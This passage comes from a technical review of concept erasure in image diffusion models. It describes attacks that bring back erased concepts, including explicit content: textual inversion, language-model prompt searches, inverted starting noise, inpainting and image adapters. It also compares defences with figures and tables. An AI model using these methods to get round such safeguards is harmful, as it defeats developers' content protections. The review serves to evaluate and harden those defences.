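In the version of UCE that keeps the matrices close to their old values, $s$ is positive whenever $c^{\top}M^{-1}c_*\ge 0$. The substitute then lies on the line from "art" through "Van Gogh", beyond "Van Gogh". The original denoiser would probably render it as an exaggerated Van Gogh, not as something unrelated. Textual inversion may not find this exact vector, since it is limited to vectors the text encoder can output, but anything close to it ought to transfer.

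The transfer result makes it unlikely that the attack merely exploits damage from the edit, but it doesn't rule out that the learned word recreates the concept by combining others the model can still generate. Both the edited model and the original would generate a church from a word equivalent to "stone building with a steeple and stained glass", and so might a model trained without any pictures labelled as churches.

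Chen and colleagues' attack gives some idea of what the learned embeddings contain. They required each one to be a weighted sum of existing token embeddings, with no negative weights, and then looked at the tokens with the largest weights. For churches, these included "kirk", names from the Bible and things people do in church. For an ESD model that still drew garbage trucks for 4% of ordinary prompts, they included "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill". Chen and colleagues see these as associations that the edited models inherited from the original.

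That seems right for "kirk", a synonym for "church" that the erasure missed. It is less clear for "landfill", which a model could learn about without learning about garbage trucks. Separating the two cases requires running the same attack on a model without the concept. Pham and colleagues ran two small control experiments of this kind, and textual inversion did noticeably worse on concepts that were rare or absent in training.

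### Transfer in the other direction

If erasure only filters inputs, the original model should already have contained embeddings that escape the filter. In *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) looked for them without access to any edited model. When they used plain textual inversion on the original model to learn embeddings for a public figure's likeness, the embeddings failed on most of the erased models. Han and colleagues suggest that the optimiser settles close to the concept's real name, the region the erasure targeted. Objects are easier to recover. In Weng and colleagues' benchmark, object embeddings learned on the original model did better than ordinary prompts on ESD and UCE models.

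Han and colleagues then forced the search progressively further from the concept's name. They learned an embedding on a copy of the original model, trained the copy to ignore it, and repeated the cycle with a new embedding. With the best embeddings, models edited with ESD, UCE, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts produced dogs in 84% to 100% of pictures. Marc Chagall's style appeared in 49% to 86%, up from at most 1%.

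After editing, the embedding recovered Monet's style in only 9% to 29% of pictures, but it produced the style in just 50% of pictures on the unedited model, so the attack's own weakness explains part of the shortfall.

This supports the filtering explanation better than Pham and colleagues' transfer result does. The search didn't use the edited weights, so it can't have exploited anything peculiar to them. The original model must have had many inputs that produce images in Chagall's style, and each erasure method must have missed some. As before, the embeddings might still assemble the style from parts.

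The filters also differ between methods. When Han and colleagues learned an embedding for "dog" on the Forget-Me-Not model, it worked on the other three models 86% to 93% of the time. An embedding learned the same way for "English springer", a breed of spaniel, worked 92% of the time on the Forget-Me-Not model but only 2% to 12% of the time on the others. A broad concept has so many possible inputs that different edits tend to miss some of the same ones, but there may be little overlap for a single breed.

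### What the failures mean

The attack recovered nothing in two of the table's results, those for churches and English springers after Forget-Me-Not. This might suggest that Forget-Me-Not removed those concepts.

Other experiments with the same method make that doubtful. Chen and colleagues also erased churches with Forget-Me-Not, but their model still generated churches for 51.6% of ordinary prompts, and textual inversion raised this to 97.8%. The difference probably comes from how strongly each team edited its model. Forget-Me-Not had no published training details for these concepts, so Pham and colleagues adjusted the settings until the concept disappeared. The zeros therefore apply to two particular models and are weak evidence about Forget-Me-Not in general.

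A model can also resist the attack because the edit has broken it. Pham and colleagues found that some of the models on which their attack struggled drew badly even when the prompt had nothing to do with the erased concept. Their examples are models with Van Gogh's style erased, whose pictures contain obvious artefacts. They don't say whether the church and springer models had the same problem. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* makes a related distinction between methods that steer the model away from a concept and methods that destroy its ability to draw that concept. Destroying the ability counts as removal under the definition by behaviour, but it is a flaw in the method if the model also loses the ability to draw other buildings.

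A failed recovery may also mean that the search was too weak. In Han and colleagues' tests on ESD models, two attacks that search over words recovered no English springers, embeddings learned on other erased models recovered 2% to 5%, and the search that avoids the obvious answer recovered 13%. Pham and colleagues, who learned the embedding on the edited model, recovered 48.2%. The two teams used different variants of ESD, so the last figure isn't strictly comparable, but anyone who had run only the first two attacks would have reported a complete erasure. Zero recovery is good evidence of removal only when several stronger searches also fail and the model can still draw closely related things.

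### Newer models with a different text route

All these results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Flux, an open-weight family from Black Forest Labs, replaces the U-Net with a transformer and uses two text encoders. CLIP supplies a coarse summary of the prompt, while T5, an encoder trained only on text, supplies up to 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Flux puts the T5 vectors and the image's own vectors into one sequence and computes attention over all of them together, instead of using separate cross-attention layers. Someone who can set the T5 vectors freely controls about a million numbers, nearly 18 times as many as in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

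Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, found that several older attacks work poorly on Flux. Ring-A-Bell, the tool behind the adversarial prompts in Weng and colleagues' benchmark, subtracts the embeddings of prompts without a concept from those of prompts with it, and looks for words near the result. This finds near-synonyms with CLIP, but with T5 Jiang and colleagues got words like "matter" and "leader". They also report that optimising the CLIP embeddings had a negligible effect on the picture, as one would expect when CLIP provides only a coarse summary of the prompt. Textual inversion in its old form can therefore do little to recover an erased concept, even if the model still retains it.

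The erasures on Flux look even more like input filtering. Jiang and colleagues plotted the attention that image patches pay to each token and found that all the erasure methods they examined suppress attention to the tokens that name the concept. Their attack, ReFlux, restores that attention by training a small set of weights (3.57 MB), so it requires an adversary who can change the model. UnlearnDiffAtk, one of the attacks they compared it with, keeps the weights fixed and uses them to search for tokens to add to the prompt.

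UnlearnDiffAtk and ReFlux performed similarly on ten everyday categories, including cars, dogs and shoes. After erasure with EraseAnything, a method designed for Flux, a classifier found the object in 25.4% of images with ordinary prompts, 92.8% with UnlearnDiffAtk and 95.3% with ReFlux. The UnlearnDiffAtk figure is less certain because the attack often produced corrupted images on Flux, and classifiers are unreliable on those.

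Van Gogh's style was much harder to recover. Even with changed weights, the classifier ranked it first for only 4% to 20% of pictures, depending on the erasure method. The erasures may not be the reason, since *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) notes that Flux already seems to lack many art styles. Jiang and colleagues don't give the unedited model's rate for Van Gogh, so it's impossible to tell how much there was to recover.

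The attacks they compared did not include textual inversion through T5, which would be the closest equivalent to Pham and colleagues' test. More recent work on Flux has also relied on prompt attacks. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) used four of them to test its erasure method, and *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) used UnlearnDiffAtk, in both cases only for explicit content. A method that does well in those tests could still fail against a learned embedding. *TINA* (2026) recovered parachutes from PixArt, another model with a transformer denoiser, after erasure with ESD, but it did so through the starting noise rather than the text.

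### What words alone can do

An adversary can recover some erased concepts without embedding access. In *Erased but Exploitable*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested an adversary who could only submit prompts to an edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and look at the pictures. A language model writes ten descriptions of the concept that avoid its name, and other models score the resulting pictures for whether the concept is present, how well they match the original request and how good they look. The language model then uses the scores to write new descriptions, up to a limit of 100 pictures per request. The attack also uses a separate, publicly available text encoder to find words whose embeddings lie near the concept.

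They tested this on golf balls, using 50 prompts and a classifier not used in the search. The model edited with Receler, the adversarially trained method that resisted prompts well in Weng and colleagues' tests, generated no golf balls from ordinary prompts but generated them for 92% of prompts after the search. Ring-A-Bell had reached only 8%. Without the suggested words, the search still reached 86%, so most of its success came from repeated rewording rather than from embeddings.

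Their UCE model went from 88% to 100%, but at 88% the edit had hardly erased anything to begin with. Pham and colleagues' UCE model drew golf balls in only 0.2% of pictures with ordinary prompts, which again shows that two models edited with the same method can behave very differently.

On explicit content, the search succeeded for an average of 97.8% of prompts across five erasure methods, using about 32 images per prompt. UnlearnDiffAtk, the source of many published robustness figures, succeeded for 56.2% even though it had access to the weights, so more access doesn't help if the search uses it poorly.

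The comparison with ordinary prompts favors the attack, because the search can generate up to 100 pictures and keep the best. A model that drew a golf ball in 1% of its pictures would produce at least one in 63% of 100-picture runs. The prompts may also describe a golf ball well enough for the model to put one together from its knowledge of small white balls and lawns. But an ordinary English sentence can convey far less visual detail than an embedding fitted to photographs, so most of the detail in the picture has to come from the model.

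The search is also hard to block by screening prompts. A standard gibberish detector flagged all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts but only 26% of those that Komaei Koma and colleagues generated. It also flagged 51% of the original prompts in the explicit-content benchmark, so a provider using it would reject ordinary requests more often than these attacks.

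## Hardened denoisers, and routes through starting noise and images

Attacks that recover an erased concept can also help erase it more thoroughly. A developer can run textual inversion on their own edited model, find an embedding that brings the concept back, erase that embedding too, and repeat. Several methods harden a denoiser in roughly this way. The best of them make textual inversion much less successful, but usually weaken the model's other abilities somewhat. These methods mostly search for text embeddings, though, and an adversary with the weights can also choose the starting noise or supply an image.

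### Searching for embeddings and erasing them

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) has two stages. The search stage erases a concept with negative guidance, much as ESD does, and then runs textual inversion on the edited model, using pictures of the concept generated by the original model. It adds the learned embedding to a list, erases it as well, and searches again.

Erasing a list of synonyms would take less work, but textual inversion still recovered churches after synonyms for "church" were erased. Karthik Nandakumar, one of STEREO's developers, explains in MBZUAI's *A two-stage approach for making AI image generators safer* that after an erasure cuts some links between text and images, "many other embeddings in the text space" still lead to the unwanted content.

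Erasing again and again ruins the model. In a test on explicit content, FID rose from 14.1 to 50.3 by the last round, and textual inversion still succeeded 55% of the time. Srivatsan and colleagues therefore throw the edited model away and keep only the list. In the second stage they go back to the original model and erase everything on the list at once. Leaving out some scaling factors, they train the denoiser to predict

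$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)+\Delta_a-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i,\qquad \Delta_j=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_j)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing).$$

Here $c_1,\dots,c_K$ come from the list, and $c_a$ is an anchor prompt that mentions the concept in some setting, such as "parachute in the sky". Adding the anchor's term and subtracting the average of the parachute terms roughly cancels the parachute and leaves the sky.

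The anchor makes a big difference. When Srivatsan and colleagues used the same list with ESD's loss, textual inversion succeeded 36% of the time and FID was 38.1. With the loss from Ablating Concepts, FID was a tolerable 19.9, but the attack succeeded 86% of the time. With STEREO's own loss, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and FID was about 15. Much of the reduction in attack success comes from the loss rather than the search. With only the concept's name on the list, the attack succeeded 46% of the time, far less than the 86% for ordinary ESD. Adding one learned embedding lowered this to 8.4%, and adding a second lowered it to 4.2%.

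The erased object was the tench, a kind of fish. Textual inversion recovered it in 9.8% of pictures from the STEREO model and 97.2% from the unedited one. Three other methods meant to be robust hardly helped. The rates were 93.6% for RECE, 92.6% for RACE, which uses a faster, one-step search, and 91.0% for AdvUnlearn, which adversarially trains the text encoder instead of the denoiser. Textual inversion recovered Van Gogh's style in 17.0% of pictures from STEREO and 68.0% from the unedited model. The test pictures were new, but STEREO trains against textual inversion, so these results are weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

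### Cheaper searches

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) avoids textual inversion, which is slow. It leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged and inserts a small trainable module, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer. The erasers add only 0.37% to the U-Net's parameters. They learn ESD's reversed-guidance target, with a penalty for changing parts of the image where attention to the concept's name is low.

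Huang and colleagues alternate this training with a search for a soft prompt, a few learned embeddings $e_{\text{adv}}$ that follow the concept's name $e_c$ in the prompt. The search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,[e_c;e_{\text{adv}}])-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,e_c)\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $\theta'$ is the model with its erasers and $\theta$ the model without them. The extra embeddings should make the edited model predict what the original would have predicted for the name alone. The erasers then train against the new soft prompt, and so on. The procedure needs no photographs.

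Since the name always stays in the prompt, this search may never get far from it. That would help explain why Receler resists adversarial prompts much better than it resists embeddings learned on the edited model itself. Using such embeddings, Weng and colleagues recovered erased objects in an average of 56.0% of pictures, with rates of 92.0% for dogs, 90.0% for trucks and 18.0% for birds. Receler also has a more basic weakness in an open-weight release, because the original weights are still there and anyone can delete the erasers to get the original denoiser back.

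Gong and colleagues' RECE finds substitute embeddings by least squares and erases them by formula, which is much faster. But each round only multiplies the key and value matrices by another invertible matrix $T$. A product of invertible matrices is also invertible, so after any number of rounds there is still an embedding for which the denoiser behaves as it did originally. Further rounds could move that embedding out of the text encoder's reach, but in practice they don't move it far enough. According to *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, textual inversion recovered objects in 58.2% of pictures after RECE, compared with 71.2% after UCE.

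### How many embeddings does a concept have?

In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) investigated why erasing one embedding fails while erasing a few can succeed. They ran textual inversion on the original model and collected the embeddings from its later steps, all of which already produced the concept. The cosine similarities between these embeddings were 0.6 to 1.0 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When they erased one with Ablating Concepts, the others stopped producing the concept too. They then ran textual inversion on the edited model and found a new embedding for the concept, whose similarity to the old ones was only 0.3 to 0.4. So the erasure had covered embeddings close to the erased one, but not this more distant one.

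Nguyen and colleagues propose that a concept occupies a subspace, meaning all the weighted sums of a few embeddings, instead of a single point. To test this, they repeated the search and erasure several times. After $t$ rounds, they put the embeddings found so far into the columns of a matrix $S_t$, and measured how well these account for an embedding $x$ from a later round:

$$\cos\left(x,\;S_t(S_t^{\top}S_t)^{-1}S_t^{\top}x\right).$$

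The second vector is the part of $x$ that the earlier embeddings can reproduce. The average score passed 0.6 once they had three embeddings. Three random directions in a 768-dimensional space would score only about 0.06, so the searches do keep finding related embeddings. They then used STEREO's second stage to erase either two or three embeddings. Textual inversion still succeeded 85.32% of the time after two were erased, but only 3.21% of the time after three were.

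That striking drop doesn't show that three embeddings span the concept. A cosine of 0.6 means only 36% of the new embedding's squared length lies in the subspace. Every search in the main experiments started from the embedding of the word "toy". If these searches did too, their results would overlap somewhat whatever the concept was. STEREO's results on explicit content also show no jump at three, since the concept's name and one learned embedding were nearly enough.

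Nguyen and colleagues built on this idea with SuMa, a method that maps the target concept to a nearby one. Early in textual inversion, the embedding usually produces images of something more general than the target, such as an ordinary cat when the target is Grumpy Cat. SuMa collects one early and one final embedding from each search. It then trains the key and value matrices to project the final embeddings onto the subspace of the early ones, and adds the loss from Ablating Concepts. After training, the model generates semi-trailer trucks in place of garbage trucks and other dogs in place of English springers.

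On three objects (English springers, garbage trucks and golf balls), textual inversion succeeded 12% of the time against SuMa and 5% against STEREO. FID was 18.3 for SuMa and 27.3 for STEREO, compared with 17.0 for the unedited model. STEREO seems to do much more damage here than in its own paper, where erasing the tench raised FID only from 14.1 to 16.5. Nguyen and colleagues used their own reimplementation, which may explain part of the difference, though *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* also found heavy damage from STEREO.

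One of their side experiments complicates the input-filtering explanation. When they trained the key and value matrices without the extra loss, textual inversion still found an embedding that drew the concept in the edited model, but that embedding didn't draw it in the original. Embeddings learned on ESD and UCE models usually do transfer, and the algebra for UCE suggests they should when UCE has erased a single embedding. Erasing several at once could move the substitute embedding somewhere that means nothing to the original model. So an embedding may fail to transfer just because the concept has a very different label in the edited model, and not because the embedding exploits damage.

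### Erasing without using the concept's name

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, attribute erasure's weakness to the use of a prompt in training. They searched the original model and an ESD model for embeddings that produce images in Van Gogh's style, at various distances from the embedding of his name. In the original model, they found such embeddings across a wide range of distances. ESD had blocked the ones close to the name but left most of the rest.

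Their alternative is to subtract a task vector. They fine-tune a copy of the model to generate the concept, record how the weights changed, and move the original weights the opposite way:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta,\qquad \theta'=\theta-\alpha\tau.$$

No prompt enters the subtraction, so there is no reason for the edit to work only near the concept's name.

They tested this on a model that draws handwritten digits from a "prompt" of only eight numbers, which is small enough to search almost exhaustively. Allowing $L$ values for each number gives a grid of $L^8$ prompts, or 390,625 if $L$ is 5, and a computer can try them all. When they erased the digit 0 by fine-tuning the model to draw other digits instead, the search still found prompts that very often produced a 0. When they subtracted a task vector instead, even the best prompt in each grid produced a 0 much less often. This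 is close to the worst-case measurement that nobody can make on a real denoiser, although the prompt here has eight numbers rather than 59,136.

In a large model, $\alpha is hard to choose because too small a value leaves the concept in place and too large a value harms everything else. Pham and colleagues developed a search for this called Diverse Inversion, which learns many embeddings for the concept in parallel and requires them to differ from one another and from the concept's name. A developer can then adjust $\alpha$, and choose which weights to edit, by checking whether these embeddings still produce the concept. Diverse Inversion uses learned embeddings as a test set, whereas STEREO trains on them.

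### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* compares seven methods on ten objects and three artistic styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It starts by distinguishing between avoiding a concept and destroying the ability to draw it. If that ability is destroyed, the word "church" should still guide the model towards churches, but the model will draw the nearest thing it can.

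The seven methods include plain gradient ascent, which trains the model on 500 pictures of the concept with the sign of the loss flipped, so it gets worse at them. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the share for concepts that the edit should have left alone. In the unedited model's pictures, the classifier recognised the object 78.0% of the time.

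| Method | Ordinary prompts | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Extra noise, best of 24 | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
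| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

With ordinary prompts, the methods perform almost equally well. Textual inversion separates them into two groups, and the group that resists it does much worse on other concepts. After STEREO or gradient ascent, the model produces roughly a third fewer recognisable images of concepts that were not targeted for removal. General damage may therefore explain some of their low recovery rates. Running the same attack for an unrelated object on the same edited models would help test this. If that attack also failed, damage would be the more likely explanation.

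The "extra noise" column comes from a probe that adds more random noise than usual after each denoising step, without optimising anything. Generation then covers a wider range of latents and may produce the concept by chance. The researchers tried 24 noise settings per prompt and kept the picture that CLIP scored as closest to the concept. As in the golf-ball test, this selection probably explains a good part of the result.

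ESD-x generates the object in 3.6% of ordinary pictures, so 24 independent attempts would produce it at least once 59% of the time, well above the 30.7% in the table. The individual cases are more interesting, because the probe recovered churches from STEREO and gradient-ascent models on prompts where textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had both failed.

Another probe is inpainting, in which the model fills in a missing part of a picture. The researchers masked the centre of pictures showing the erased concept and had each edited model complete them. The task-vector model, which resists textual inversion well, painted recognisable pieces of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Classifier scores range only from 61.7% to 69.1% across the seven methods, because the classifier processes the whole picture and the mask covers only 19% of it. CLIP scores for the masked area alone separate the methods better,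 falling from 29.5 for the unedited model to 25.9 for the task-vector model and 22.7 for STEREO.

Finally, the researchers gradually strengthened each edit and watched what the model drew in place of the concept. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one consistent replacement, as expected if they destroy the concept. The two ESD variants produced varied pictures, much like those from an empty prompt. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a model that avoids the concept can also settle on a consistent replacement. The methods don't divide cleanly into destruction and avoidance, and STEREO in particular looks different when the attack doesn't go through the text.

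### Finishing a picture that the original model began

To test this, the researchers had the original model run the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps for a picture of the concept, then gave the unfinished latent to an edited model to complete.

| Method | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% |
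| Task vector | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% |

With a 5-step head start, STEREO does about as well as the task vector, but with a 10-step head start it finishes the object more than three times as often. The task-vector model received the same unfinished pictures and draws other concepts better than STEREO does, so neither the head start nor general damage to the task-vector model explains the whole difference. STEREO's denoiser can apparently still continue a partly drawn church, a situation its training never covered because its search varied only the text embedding.

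For this attack, an adversary needs the original model, which they can download if the target model is derived from Stable Diffusion. They can also start from any photograph instead of a half-finished generation.

### From a picture back to its starting noise

DDIM inversion, named after the denoising diffusion implicit models sampler, is a common way to find the starting latent for a photograph. Image editors use it to change part of a photograph while keeping most of it.

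The method depends on a sampler that adds no fresh randomness, so that each latent determines the next. Let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the share of the original signal left at step $t$, close to 1 for a clean picture and close to 0 for pure noise. From the current latent $z_t$, the denoiser predicts the noise $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, and subtracting it gives an estimate of the clean latent:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

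To generate, the sampler mixes the same predicted noise back in at the slightly lower level of the previous step:

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c).$$

Inversion mixes it back in at a slightly higher level:

$$z_{t+1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c).$$

It starts from the compressed photograph and repeats this until it reaches the noise level at which generation begins.

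Suppose a latent is a single number, 2.00, at a point where $\bar\alpha$ is 0.9 and the next value is 0.8. If the denoiser predicts noise of 0.5, the clean estimate is 1.94 and the inverted latent is 1.96. Generating from 1.96 gives exactly 2.00 if the denoiser predicts 0.5 again, but 1.98 if it predicts 0.6. Inversion therefore loses accuracy when the denoiser's prediction changes from one step to the next, and small errors can build up over the run.

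This procedure does not require the concept's name. When Weng and colleagues inverted pictures on Receler models and regenerated them with an empty prompt, the erased object appeared in 94.4% of the results. When they included the object's name in the prompt during regeneration, the rate fell to 59.7%. Leaving the prompt empty helps the attack because it doesn't trigger an edit that responds to the name.

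Latents inverted on the original model also work, and its exact version doesn't matter much. On Receler models based on Stable Diffusion 1.4, latents from version 1.5 worked 90.5% of the time, compared with 79.0% for latents from version 1.4. For UCE, using latents from version 1.5 instead of 1.4 lowered the rate from 95.2% to 78.1%. However, all these latents came from pictures of the object, so the object may have come from the latents rather than the models.

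### A defence that runs during generation

Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, IRECE, which needs no retraining. Partway through generation, it checks which parts of the latent attend most strongly to the erased concept's name. It marks these in a mask $M$, with 1 for the marked positions and 0 elsewhere, and replaces them with fresh random noise $\xi$:

$$z_t^*=(1-M)\odot z_t+M\odot\xi.$$

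The symbol $\odot$ means position-by-position multiplication. Generation then continues, and the edited model has to fill the gap from noise that contains no trace of the original picture. In the hardest setting, with latents inverted on the edited model and an empty prompt, the recovery rate fell from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler, from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. The drop was much larger for some objects than for others. With Receler, the rate fell from 94.7% to 20.0% for trucks, but only from 100% to 74.7% for cars.

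IRECE can protect a hosted service, but anyone who runs the model themselves can switch it off, as with the methods that only steer the sampler. One version of IRECE also takes its attention maps from the unedited model, because an edited model may no longer be able to locate the erased concept. A provider can keep the unedited model on its own server, but including it in an open-weight release would give users a model that can still generate that concept.

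### How likely is the recovered noise?

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) require inversion to recover a latent that both reconstructs the picture well and looks like one the sampler might have drawn at random. A good reconstruction alone could prove too little, because a model given a strange enough starting latent might reproduce any picture, including pictures of things it can't otherwise generate.

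Generation starts from $d=4\times64\times64=16{,}384$ independent numbers from a standard bell curve. The negative log-likelihood of a latent $z$ is then

$$-\log p(z)=\frac d2\log(2\pi)+\frac12\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

and lower values mean more likely. Random latents almost always score close to 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. A latent of all zeros scores about 15,060, which makes it the most likely single point, but random sampling never produces anything like it and the model draws poorly from it. What counts is being close to the usual range, not having the lowest possible score.

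Rusanovsky and colleagues compare three sets of scores. They invert pictures of the erased concept, $E$, and ordinary photographs from the COCO collection, $R$, and set both against random latents, $\mathcal N$. Their relative distance is

$$d(E,R)=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(E,\mathcal N)}{\mathrm{EMD}(R,\mathcal N)},$$

where EMD, the earth mover's distance, is how far one would have to shift the scores in one set, on average, to turn it into the other. A value near 1 means that the erased concept's latents are no stranger than those of ordinary photographs. A successful erasure should give a high value.

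They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, including churches, parachutes, tench and Van Gogh's style, though not every method on every concept. The reconstructions were good on average, with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 25 decibels, or a typical error of at most about 14 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The highest relative distance was only 2.49, for parachutes after ESD. Many distances were close to the unedited model's, and some were below 1.

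To check that the inversion couldn't make just any picture look likely, they cut a picture of a church into small patches and shuffled them. The original picture's latent scored 23,050, about two standard deviations below the random average. The shuffled picture's latent scored 23,890, about seven standard deviations above the average, and its reconstruction was poor, at 15 decibels. The test can therefore reject some pictures, and does so more reliably than reconstruction quality would with no limit on the latent.

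The test is still weaker than it sounds, because the formula depends only on $\lVert z\rVert$, the latent's length. Any latent of about the right length passes, even if its numbers form a clear outline of a church. A normal score for one latent also doesn't show how often random sampling would lead to a church. That depends on how many such latents there are, and in 16,384 dimensions the chance of landing near any particular one is practically zero.

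Rusanovsky and colleagues found at least ten different latents that regenerate each of several pictures. For each latent, they began with an unrelated photograph, adjusted its compressed latent until the image decoder turned it into the target picture, and then inverted the result. For an ESD model with the tench erased, the average cosine distance between the latents was 0.69, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. A developer therefore can't close this route by blocking just one latent per picture. But much of the variety comes from the image decoder, which none of these erasures edits, because it turns many different compressed latents into nearly the same picture.

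### Pictures as prompts

A picture can also enter a denoiser alongside the text. IP-Adapter, an add-on that researchers at Tencent released in 2023, runs a reference picture through CLIP's image encoder and converts the result into a few vectors, $c_{\text{img}}$. Each cross-attention layer then computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V+\lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V',\qquad K'=W'_K\,c_{\text{img}},\quad V'=W'_V\,c_{\text{img}}.$$

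The left-hand term handles the text as usual. The right-hand term handles the picture with its own matrices, $W'_K$ and $W'_V$, and $\lambda$ scales this term. Training the adapter changes only the new weights, so people can use an adapter made for a base model with other models fine-tuned from it.

An image adapter seems to bypass UCE's edit. UCE changes only the matrices that process the text, and a picture of a church would go through the adapter's matrices instead. With an empty text prompt, the edited model should draw almost what the original would have drawn. ESD-u changes other parts of the denoiser, so it would also affect images generated through the adapter. Receler's erasers might too, if they come after the adapter's contribution, although they were never trained on such inputs. These are predictions from the architecture. Weng and colleagues' benchmark covers prompts, learned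 embeddings and inverted latents, but not adapters.

Co-Erasing, a method from 2025, describes the concept with a prompt and images that the model generates from it, and uses negative guidance to train the denoiser away from both. An image of a church usually also contains sky and grass, so the method uses the text to pick out the church's visual features and tries to leave the others alone. The images give the edit more information about the concept than its name alone, but the training doesn't involve inverted latents, so the starting-noise route would need a separate test.

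## Erasing a concept in the text encoder instead

Hardening a denoiser usually weakens it, and an adversary may still recover the erased concept through the starting noise. Other methods leave the denoiser unchanged and edit the text encoder, so that "church" no longer produces an embedding from which the denoiser draws a church. These methods resist adversarial prompts better than most denoiser edits, but they offer little protection once someone has the weights, because that person can usually download the original encoder for free and swap it back in.

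### The case for the encoder

Concept information seems to be more concentrated in the text encoder than in the denoiser. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) builds on causal tracing by Samyadeep Basu and colleagues. Causal tracing disrupts a model's input, then restores the original activations in one layer at a time to find which layer recovers the right image. In CLIP's text encoder, restoring the first self-attention layer alone did this for a range of visual attributes. In the denoiser, the same research found the information spread across many layers, as Farashah and colleagues note.

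Editing experiments only partly support this. When Fuchi and Takagi (2024) changed only the first self-attention layer in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, the model still drew Snoopy. Snoopy disappeared when they changed the encoder's feed-forward layers, and sooner when they also changed the last self-attention layer. Zhang and colleagues found that training the encoder's first layer was enough to erase objects and styles, but explicit content required more layers. Tracing can show which encoder layer connects the word "church" to the right embedding, but it doesn't show where the model stores what a church looks like, which may be in the denoiser.

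Fuchi and Takagi's method can erase a concept by editing the text encoder in seven to eight seconds, using four photographs of the concept. It uses the loss from textual inversion with the sign reversed, and changes the encoder's weights instead of a token embedding. Training makes the denoiser worse at reconstructing the photographs from a caption that names the concept, and stops before the encoder has changed much. Afterwards, "Eiffel Tower" produced other towers and "Snoopy" produced dogs. The method failed on churches and parachutes. Fuchi and Takagi suspect that "church" covers too large an area of the encoder's representation for a slight change to move it.

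The last argument is that a developer who erases a concept from one text encoder can install the edited encoder in many image generators without training any of them. This is possible because people who customise Stable Diffusion often keep its text encoder fixed, and image generators use only a few different encoders.

### Training the encoder against an attack

AdvUnlearn, the method of Zhang and colleagues, treats erasure as two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem looks for an adversarial prompt $c_{\text{adv}}$ that brings the concept back, and the outer problem changes the model so that this prompt stops working:

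$$\min_{\theta}\;\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c_{\text{adv}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\tilde c)\rVert_2^2\right],$$

$$c_{\text{adv}}=\arg\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c')-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_e)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Here $c_e$ is the concept's name, $\theta^*$ are the original weights, and $\theta$ are the edited ones. Training may change either the encoder's weights or the denoiser's. The inner search puts learned embeddings in front of the name to make the edited model predict what the original would predict for the name alone. The outer step then applies ESD's loss to the resulting prompt. The term weighted by $\gamma$ keeps the model close to the original on ordinary prompts $\tilde c$, such as "a photo of a" followed by an everyday object. Zhang and colleagues used 243 of these prompts,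 after using a language model to remove any related to the erased concept.

Training alternates between the two problems, much as Receler does with its erasers. It is slow, taking about 15 hours according to Farashah and colleagues.

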